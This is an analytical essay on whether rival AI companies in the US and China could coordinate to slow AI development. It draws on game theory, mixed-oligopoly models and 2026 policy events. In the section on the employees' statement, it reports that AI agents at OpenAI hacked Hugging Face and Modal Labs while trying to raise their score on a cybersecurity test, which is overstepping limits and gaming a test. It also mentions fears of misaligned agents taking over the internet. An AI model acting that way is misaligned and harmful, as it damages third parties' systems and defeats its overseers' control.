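AI companies' missions often sound alike but lead to different policies. OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic's purpose is very similar. Yet the two argued publicly in February 2026, after Anthropic ran television commercials mocking advertising in chatbots. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the commercials dishonest and complained that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people", while he said OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who could not pay for a subscription. Each company's position suits its sources of revenue, but each can also defend its position by citing its mission. Anthropic does not want advertisers to influence what Claude tells people, and OpenAI does not want to leave poorer people without AI.

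Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, disagrees with both about who should decide what is safe. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" is itself a risk. A private understanding among the leading companies would alarm a company with that belief, even if its purpose was safety.

### Companies that believe they should lead

A company may refuse to slow down because it believes the world is safer with it in the lead. It may think that whoever leads will largely determine how dangerous AI is, that it would be more careful than its rivals, and that one of them would overtake it if it held back. No side payment would then make up for losing the lead. The company would resemble the impatient maverick described earlier, except that a larger share of the market would not persuade it to slow down.

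Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety methods because employees and customers prefer them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works better when the careful company is ahead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

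However, Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot easily test whether Anthropic would stop, because Anthropic itself would judge whether AI could be built safely.

Nor does believing that you should lead always mean refusing to slow down. Suppose a company thinks that the chance of a disaster is 10% if it leads a race and 30% if its rival does, and that a joint slowdown would halve either figure. Suppose also that it would be sure to keep its lead in a race, but has a probability x of losing it in a slowdown. The chance of a disaster in a slowdown is then

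5(1 − x) + 15x = 5 + 10x per cent.

This is below 10% if x is less than 0.5. If the company trusted its rival less, and thought the chance under that rival was 90% instead of 30%, it would need to be more certain of staying ahead and would accept the slowdown only if x was below about 0.13.

The rival may believe the same about itself, with the 10% and 30% reversed. If its probability of overtaking in a race is y, it puts the chance of a disaster at 30 − 20y per cent. A slowdown that kept it in second place would make that chance 15%, so it would agree unless y was above 0.75. Two companies that each consider themselves three times safer than the other could therefore both accept a slowdown, provided it kept them in the same order and the follower was not too confident of overtaking. But neither would want to slow down alone. A leader that did so would expect to be overtaken, which by its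 own estimate would raise the chance of a disaster from 10% to 30%.

### The dropped pause commitments

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

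This is how the company in the example would behave. It would not pause alone if that meant losing the lead, but it might if it was far enough ahead. A company that just wanted to win would also drop the commitments, so one cannot tell from the decision which kind of company Anthropic is. The two kinds would behave differently only if rivals offered to slow down and would actually do it.

Critics object that the decision made such an offer less likely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks the earlier policy was already inadequate because it focused on future catastrophes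 and neglected harm from current models. She says the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say it has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

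Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to do the work of improving AI. This is strong evidence that it is in a race and that its business depends on one of the developments it warns about. It is much harder to establish whether it is doing this "in the name of the greater good", as the signatories put it, or for money.

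In an essay from the same month, Amodei denies that the Race to the Top is a sprint to finish safe AI before a rival finishes a dangerous version, and he proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He says Anthropic has taken first steps on its own, including giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. These steps answer the charge that Anthropic only talks about safety, but not the charge that it is helping to speed up the race, which Amodei partly concedes.

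The signatories do not agree on what should happen instead. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Some run groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. These interests do not make their criticism wrong. People who want opposite things can agree that one company should not dominate and still be unable to agree on a common pace for AI development.

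### What the founders believe

Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He has since argued for releasing AI gradually, so that society can get used to each new model before a stronger one arrives. On this view, a company that held back its models for years and then released a very powerful one could make the world less safe.

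Amodei also expects both great benefits and serious danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that governments should be able to block their release if they fail safety tests. He worries that AI could help an authoritarian government take or keep power. He also thinks many people may permanently lose their jobs, and suggests paying them an income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. A company that supports such a tax is less likely to join a tacit agreement to offer the public little, although supporting a future tax costs it nothing today.

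Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. He wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems, above all in science. He has said he would have preferred a slower, more scientific path to AGI, with international cooperation like that at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 2023, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

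Musk warned in 2014 that building AI was like "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He argues that AI will be safest if it seeks the truth and is curious about the universe, because it would then find people interesting enough to preserve. He therefore objects to some of the safety restrictions that other companies put on their models.

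Mark Zuckerberg has been the least worried of the five. In 2017 he called predictions of an AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work and have people live on a share of the output. A founder who sees widespread access as the main protection against concentrated power has little reason to support restraints that limit access.

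These beliefs matter more in some companies than in others, because the five leaders have very different amounts of control.

| Leader | Control over the company | Who could overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Musk (SpaceX, owner of xAI) | Most of the votes | Nobody without Musk's consent, apart from courts and regulators |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | About 61% of the votes | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent, apart from courts and regulators |
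| Amodei (Anthropic) | A share in the founders' joint 50.1% | A board majority chosen by the trust, unless founders and employees overrule the trust |
| Altman (OpenAI) | No special votes | The board, which the foundation appoints |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No special votes in Alphabet | Google's chief executive, and ultimately its founders, who have about 51% of Alphabet's votes |

DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, partly so that a separate body could oversee its most powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021. If DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis supported a slowdown, he would still have to persuade Google's leaders, who also have to consider its search and cloud computing businesses.

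Control by one person can make coordination easier, because Musk or Zuckerberg could agree to a restraint and carry it out despite investors' objections. But either could abandon it just as easily. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves. Popular AI reports that if a majority of them cannot decide how to use their special share, its votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. A serious disagreement among the founders about a slowdown could therefore give investors more influence over that decision.

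### The feuds

Distrust among these founders predates most of their companies. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from building AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him in an email that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but worried that Musk wanted too much control himself. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Both emails became public through his lawsuit.

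Amodei later said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to follow their own vision with people they trusted. Musk presented xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all believed they should not leave others to build AI alone, and each new company added a competitor. Each group also believed its own company was the safest, and they cannot all be right.

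Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had paid for. In February 2025, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board rejected the offer. In May 2026, a jury rejected his claims, for which he had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The following month, a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in which Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to take them.

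The emails, lawsuits and takeover offer are on record, but the motives behind them remain uncertain. Musk may have sued because he cared about the mission, because he wanted to slow down a competitor, or both. It is also unclear why he supported a pause while he was starting a company that needed time to catch up. Stories about which founders dislike each other are poor evidence of motive and a poor basis for predicting whether a restraint would last.

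The feuds can still make coordination harder, whatever the motives. An executive who has seen old emails read out in court will be more careful about what they write to a rival. If Musk proposed a slowdown, Altman might suspect a trick. In the earlier example, a company that trusts its rival less needs to be more certain that it will not lose its place. Feuding companies would therefore need better ways to check on each other than friendly ones would.

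Companies with a difficult history can still work together when they can rely on a contract. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it asked Amodei to replace him and discussed merging with Anthropic, only three years after the split. Amodei declined. Google, whose lead OpenAI's founders had feared, now invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A court can enforce those agreements, but it would not be able to enforce a tacit agreement to slow down.

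## Chinese companies and the aims of the state

To predict what a Chinese rival will do, a company outside China has to consider the Chinese government as well as the rival's founders and investors. American companies would in effect face one very large competitor if the government decided prices, the pace of development and which models to publish, but at least eight if it left most of those decisions to the Chinese companies. Those companies differ from one another about as much as Google, Nvidia and Anthropic do.

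### How the state influences developers

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their model before they offer the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must test its model on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The rules mainly concern what a model tells the public. They don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to people in China, so the regulator can use the rules to delay a release but not to slow the research behind it.

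The state also invests in AI. In January 2025 it set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. An earlier fund for the chip industry has 344 billion yuan. Private spending is larger than the AI fund. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

Large Chinese companies have Communist Party committees, and in a few cases the state holds a small stake with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Outsiders can rarely tell how much these committees and directors influence business decisions.

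Chip policy affects developers more directly. The United States restricts which foreign chips they can buy, and the Chinese government adds its own restrictions because it wants China to make its own chips. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips.

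Under its AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, the government aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services and public administration. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant devices and applications to use AI by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Because these targets are for use, a government pursuing them has a reason to want cheap models, and less reason to care which company makes them or whether it earns a profit.

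### Eight companies

Huawei's interests are the closest to the state's. It sells Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, so it profits when officials tell other companies to buy Chinese chips. It says its employees own it. In 2025 it published some of its Pangu models and said this would help more people build on Ascend.

**Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and has raised money from investment funds owned by several Chinese cities. It also has private shareholders, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A month later it raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%, perhaps because it was under pressure to reduce its losses.

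**Alibaba** has faced more state intervention than most companies. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, its financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Its AI strategy nevertheless makes commercial sense, because the company publishes many of its Qwen models and rents out the computing power to run them.

**ByteDance** earns most of its money from advertising and shopping on its video apps, and generally keeps its strongest models proprietary. The state can veto some of its decisions. When the United States tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020, China added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, so ByteDance needed government permission to sell them.

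Tencent makes its money from games, advertising and payments. In early 2025 it added DeepSeek's model to its chatbot, although it also develops its own models. Tencent needed to keep its users, whereas a company trying mainly to build up its own technology might have refused to promote a rival's.

DeepSeek could put research ahead of revenue because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through the hedge fund High-Flyer. The *Financial Times* reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, but that it went back to Nvidia's chips for training after running into technical problems.

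**Moonshot** depends on private investors. Alibaba owned about 36% of it in early 2024, and Tencent has also invested.

**MiniMax** relies least on the Chinese market. More than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, much of it from a companion app and a video generator. It too listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Alibaba and Tencent have each invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. When one of these companies takes customers from another, a shareholder in both loses part of what it gains, so these stakes may discourage a price war as much as any party committee does.

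### Is "state-directed" accurate?

Much of the evidence suggests that Chinese AI is less state-directed than many American politicians say. DeepSeek had no known state funding when it became famous in January 2025. The premier, Li Qiang, invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, by which time the company had already shown its ability. In 2023 more than a hundred Chinese organisations released large models, often with help from city governments that each wanted a local champion. A central planner would hardly have wanted so much duplication. Chinese companies also kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips after officials made clear they preferred Huawei's.

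Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2025 that the Chinese government tends to loosen its rules when it thinks China is behind in technology or the economy is weak, and to tighten them when it feels secure. If they are right, today's degree of control may not last.

The evidence against central direction is weaker than it looks, because a company that has seen what happened to Alibaba may avoid a decision the government would dislike without receiving an order, and its choice would then look voluntary. Still, the state has mostly used its power to forbid things and to reward companies that help with its aims, and it leaves prices and products largely to the companies. A rival trying to understand an ordinary price cut would therefore learn more from a Chinese company's accounts than from state policy. But a joint slowdown of AI development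 would be important enough for the government to decide.

### Why Chinese companies publish their models

As in the earlier example, giving away a model is profitable when the company gains more in a related business than it loses in sales. Several Chinese developers lose few sales by publishing, because they have too few advanced chips to serve every customer who might want their models, and many foreign businesses won't send their data to China. If these customers download the model and run it on their own computers, the developer gains a reputation, suggestions from outside programmers and perhaps new staff.

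Alibaba also benefits from releasing open models because customers may rent its computers to run them, and Huawei has chips to sell. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek published more for cultural than business reasons, and that publishing earned respect and attracted talented people. Open models also suit the government because they spread quickly through the economy and make foreign developers rely on Chinese technology, and its AI Plus policy explicitly supports them.

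These motives can change separately. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, without releasing the weights. A developer with more chips and more foreign customers would have more to lose by giving its models away. An American company that wanted all developers to stop releasing open-weight models would therefore have no single Chinese motive to appeal to. But the Chinese government could stop most releases with one order if it decided that a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

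### When one firm is not trying to maximise profit

Economists call a market a mixed oligopoly when a few firms compete and at least one, usually state-owned, has aims other than profit. None of the eight companies is state-owned in the ordinary sense, but models of mixed oligopoly are still useful if the government can push a company some way towards the state's aims.

In the worked example, two companies that charge a common price P share 100 − P users equally. A mission-led company that valued each user at w, whichever company served them, preferred a common price of 60 − w. The same applies to a company that follows a government plan to spread AI. Such a company also has less to fear if the agreement collapses, because more people then use AI.

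Suppose w is 20. At a price of 60, the state-guided company earns 800 and values the 40 users at another 800, which makes 1,600. Under ordinary competition it earns nothing but values the 80 users at 1,600, so it gains nothing from colluding at 60. At a price of 40 it gets 1,800 by holding back, against 2,400 for one period if it undercuts its rival. It therefore needs a discount factor of at least 600/800, or 0.75. More generally, if it deviates by undercutting slightly, the condition is

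δ ≥ (100 − P) / (2(100 − P − w)).

| Value placed on each user (w) | Preferred common price | Critical discount factor at a price of 60 | Critical discount factor at a price of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 40 | No value is enough | 0.75 |
| 30 | 30 | No value is enough | No value is enough |

The government may instead care about national capability, and so value only users of Chinese models. For a Chinese company competing with an American one, that value works exactly like advertising revenue, so even a fairly small amount per user can rule out an equal split. The company would even sell below cost to keep foreign models out.

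Collusion between a state-guided firm and a private one can raise both firms' profits without raising the price if they choose how much to produce and each extra unit costs more than the last, as it might when a data centre is nearly full. Suppose that the price is 120 − Q, where Q is total output, and that producing q units costs q²/2. Two profit-seeking firms would charge 60 if they competed and 72 if they colluded. Now suppose that one firm is state-guided and maximises its own profit plus the benefit to customers, which is Q²/2. If the two compete, the state-guided firm makes 60 units, the private firm makes 20 and the price is 40. If they agree to make 40 units each, the price stays at 40 and each firm's profit rises from 600 to 800, because the private firm can make the 20 units it takes over for less than the state-guided firm could.

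So an agreement between a state-guided firm and a private one need not hurt customers. The economists Wen and Sasaki described a similar bargain in 2001, in which the public firm produces less and the private firm produces more. But an agreement of this kind is harder to sustain. In this example the critical discount factor is 0.67, compared with 0.52 for two profit-seeking firms. The state-guided firm is tempted to deviate by producing more, and the private firm by producing less to push the price up. If costs did not rise with output, the firms would gain nothing by moving production from one to the other, and could raise their profits only by cutting output.

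The private firms might also collude without the public one. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2017), in *Collusion in mixed oligopolies and the coordinated effects of privatization*, find that public firms that maximise the total benefit to customers and producers make such collusion harder to sustain and sometimes unprofitable, and that privatisation makes it easier. However, Colombo (2016), in *Mixed oligopolies and collusion*, shows that when the government owns only part of the firm outside the collusion, a larger public share may help the private firms collude. A state-guided company is therefore not always a safeguard against collusion, and the situation of China's AI developers is closer to partial state influence than to full state ownership.

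The models also assume that the state-guided firm values customers everywhere. A government usually cares more about its own citizens, so it might want AI to be cheap at home but accept high prices abroad. Chinese companies charge little abroad now, but they are still trying to win foreign customers. People in China who could no longer find work might keep cheap access to AI even if private companies had no commercial reason to serve them, but they would depend on the government continuing to want them to have it.

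### The campaign against price wars

The Chinese government wants AI to spread but dislikes price wars. Officials use the word *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", for competition in which everyone spends more without ending up better off. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, warned against it in July 2024, and a campaign against it has since covered solar panels, electric cars and food delivery.

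A government can announce a common term, punish companies that break it and inspect their records, the three tasks that companies find difficult. Even so, the results have been mixed. Regulators repeatedly called in Alibaba and its competitors over food-delivery subsidies in the summer of 2025, yet Alibaba kept spending heavily on them that autumn. Officials wanted solar companies to cut excess capacity, but in January 2026 the market regulator warned the companies not to do so by agreeing on prices and output. The government wants less price-cutting but no private cartels, and companies have to guess which kinds of cooperation it will allow.

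Chinese AI companies had their own price war before the campaign began. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a new model for 1 yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance then offered one for 0.8 yuan, and Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, to 0.5 yuan. Liang later said that DeepSeek had set its price slightly above cost and had not meant to start a price war.

The campaign came closest to targeting AI in February 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had together promised 4.5 billion yuan in gifts to people who used their chatbots over the Lunar New Year. The market regulator then summoned several large internet platforms, including these three, and told them to avoid involution in their promotions. The warning covered promotions in general, and there is no public sign that the government has set a minimum price for AI models.

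Some prices rose in early 2026, including Zhipu's subscription and Alibaba's charges for AI computing. The companies were short of computing power and demand was growing quickly, which is enough to explain the increases without the campaign. The government also has a good reason to leave AI prices alone. Cheap AI serves the national plan, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for it out of their other profits, whereas solar companies that sell below cost may fail and leave banks and cities with the losses.

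### Restraint across the border

If the Chinese government imposed a restraint at home, American companies would still need a reason to match it. A tacit agreement between Chinese and American companies would be difficult because they have few ways to punish each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, and most Chinese companies sell little in the United States. They compete mainly in other countries and for developers who use open-weight models.

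This matters more for the pace of development than for prices. A company that speeds up gets a better model to sell everywhere, including at home, but a foreign rival that retaliates can take customers from it only where they both sell. In the earlier condition, δL/(1 − δ) ≥ G, the gain G stays the same while the loss L shrinks to a fraction s of its original size. If G and L were originally equal, the critical discount factor becomes 1/(1 + s), which rises from 0.50 to 0.80 when the companies meet in only a quarter of their markets.

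Detection is also hard because neither side can easily see what the other is training, and Chinese companies that obtain restricted chips have a strong incentive to hide them. American companies do know a good deal about the models their Chinese rivals have finished, since anyone can test an open-weight model after its release.

Even if each company could see everything the other was doing, neither could make reliable promises without its government's support. DeepSeek cannot guarantee that the Chinese government won't tell it to go faster, and OpenAI cannot guarantee what Washington will do about chip exports.

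### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments both initially treated calls for restraint as a trick. Donald Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei, who had called for global coordination, of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

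Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. After the visit, the two governments published short, almost identical texts announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The texts differ in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

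Neither of the passages on AI restricts training, releases or computing power, or calls for any action by companies. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could keep a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it would not slow AI development.

On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be more useful for a slowdown, because each side would learn how the other decides that a model is ready for release.

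When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, China's written account attributed only one sentence on AI to Xi. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not record Trump's agreement or mention testing before release, military AI or companies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

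Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, in a television interview. He said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing, so each could quote it to the other.

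### Agreements between states and restraint between companies

An agreement between states is explicit. Each government promises something and makes its own companies comply, and the other government decides whether to believe the promise. Tacit restraint between companies involves no promise, and either can exist without the other. The incident channel, for example, doesn't require any company to restrain itself, and companies could keep their prices high in countries where they all compete even if their governments were not talking to each other.

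An agreement between states could still make tacit restraint easier. If both governments required similar tests before a release, those tests might become a focal point for companies that could not otherwise agree on what counts as careful. The tests would also make it harder to release a model suddenly. Advance notice of rivals' releases could also help companies avoid competing on price, because each would have less reason to cut its prices in the meantime.

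Governments can also protect companies that collude. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices. The makers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A jury found against them in 2013, and the court ordered them to pay about $147 million. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws. A Chinese order to slow AI development or to keep export prices high might protect companies in the same way.

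## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development together

While the US and Chinese governments were arranging their talks, the leaders of several American AI companies publicly discussed whether to slow down together. Their companies differ in revenue, ownership and beliefs, so the attempt tests how much those differences hinder coordination. The attempt began with a petition from the companies' employees.

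### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this growth. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

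Because the employees asked only for tools, people could sign without agreeing to a slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which may have helped the statement attract senior people from rival companies. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Rivals who privately want to slow down can't rely on each other until they have this knowledge.

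That summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face and of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Suppose two AI companies each rate the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 0 if they slow down alone and 4 if they race while the other slows down. Both race and each get 1. If they face the same choice repeatedly, the gain from deviating, G, is 1 and the loss in each later period, L, is 2, so the critical discount factor is 1/3. But this assumes that racing ahead once doesn't permanently decide the winner.

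Now suppose each company is so afraid of an accident that it rates racing ahead alone at only 2. It then prefers to slow down if the other does. If p is the probability that the other company slows down, slowing down is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the company slows down when p is at least 0.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company needs to trust or verify that the other is slowing down, but neither needs to be threatened with punishment. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. That would be true in either game, so we cannot tell from it which one the companies are playing.

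### Three plans for regulation

Between June and September, leaders at three of the companies also had competing plans for what governments should require. Amodei's June plan would require independent testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three dangers grow faster. The government could block a model only because of these risks, a limit meant to prevent political favouritism.

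Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the proposed body would design tests relevant to national security. Hassabis thought the industry would probably have to pay for it, because it would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

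OpenAI published its plan in September. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) describes it as a call for mandatory national legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted common tests, independent assessment, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. He also wanted countries to work out when development should slow or stop.

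All three plans would have people outside a company test its models. They differ on who would run the tests, who would pay and what would happen if a model failed. Outside testing, unlike a particular speed of development, was therefore a possible focal point for the companies.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

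He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models could teach them a great deal, so he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to stop training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
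2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step would help companies detect deviations. If the companies are playing an assurance game, this might be most of what they need. The second step is harder because they would have to choose a limit, and Amodei did not give one they could simply adopt.

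According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he ranked possible international agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. A substantial limit on the overall rate of development would be hardest.

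Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Their agreement left much open. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. On this description, slowing down is a side effect of being careful. Amodei also wanted the companies to agree on limits. Earlier in the summer, Musk had suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each other's new models, since they would have the knowledge and the incentive to find faults. Competitors would also have an incentive to delay a rival's launch.

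### The companies that refused

Within days, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm and that each can move at whatever pace its own safety work requires. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) summarises his view as leaving safety to each company. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). His position therefore allows a company to slow down, but not to make its slowdown conditional on rivals doing the same.

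Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly said that market forces were enough and that no new laws or regulations were needed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a position between the two sides. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but said that a handful of entities must not control the process. He wanted other countries, other parts of the industry and universities to take part. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected more strongly, saying that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting limits for everyone.

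Market forces might be enough if customers could tell which models were safe and the company responsible always paid for an accident, but neither condition is certain. An escaped AI system could harm people who aren't the company's customers, and the damages could exceed what any company can pay. Zuckerberg is still right that a company can act alone, and liability gives it a reason to do so.

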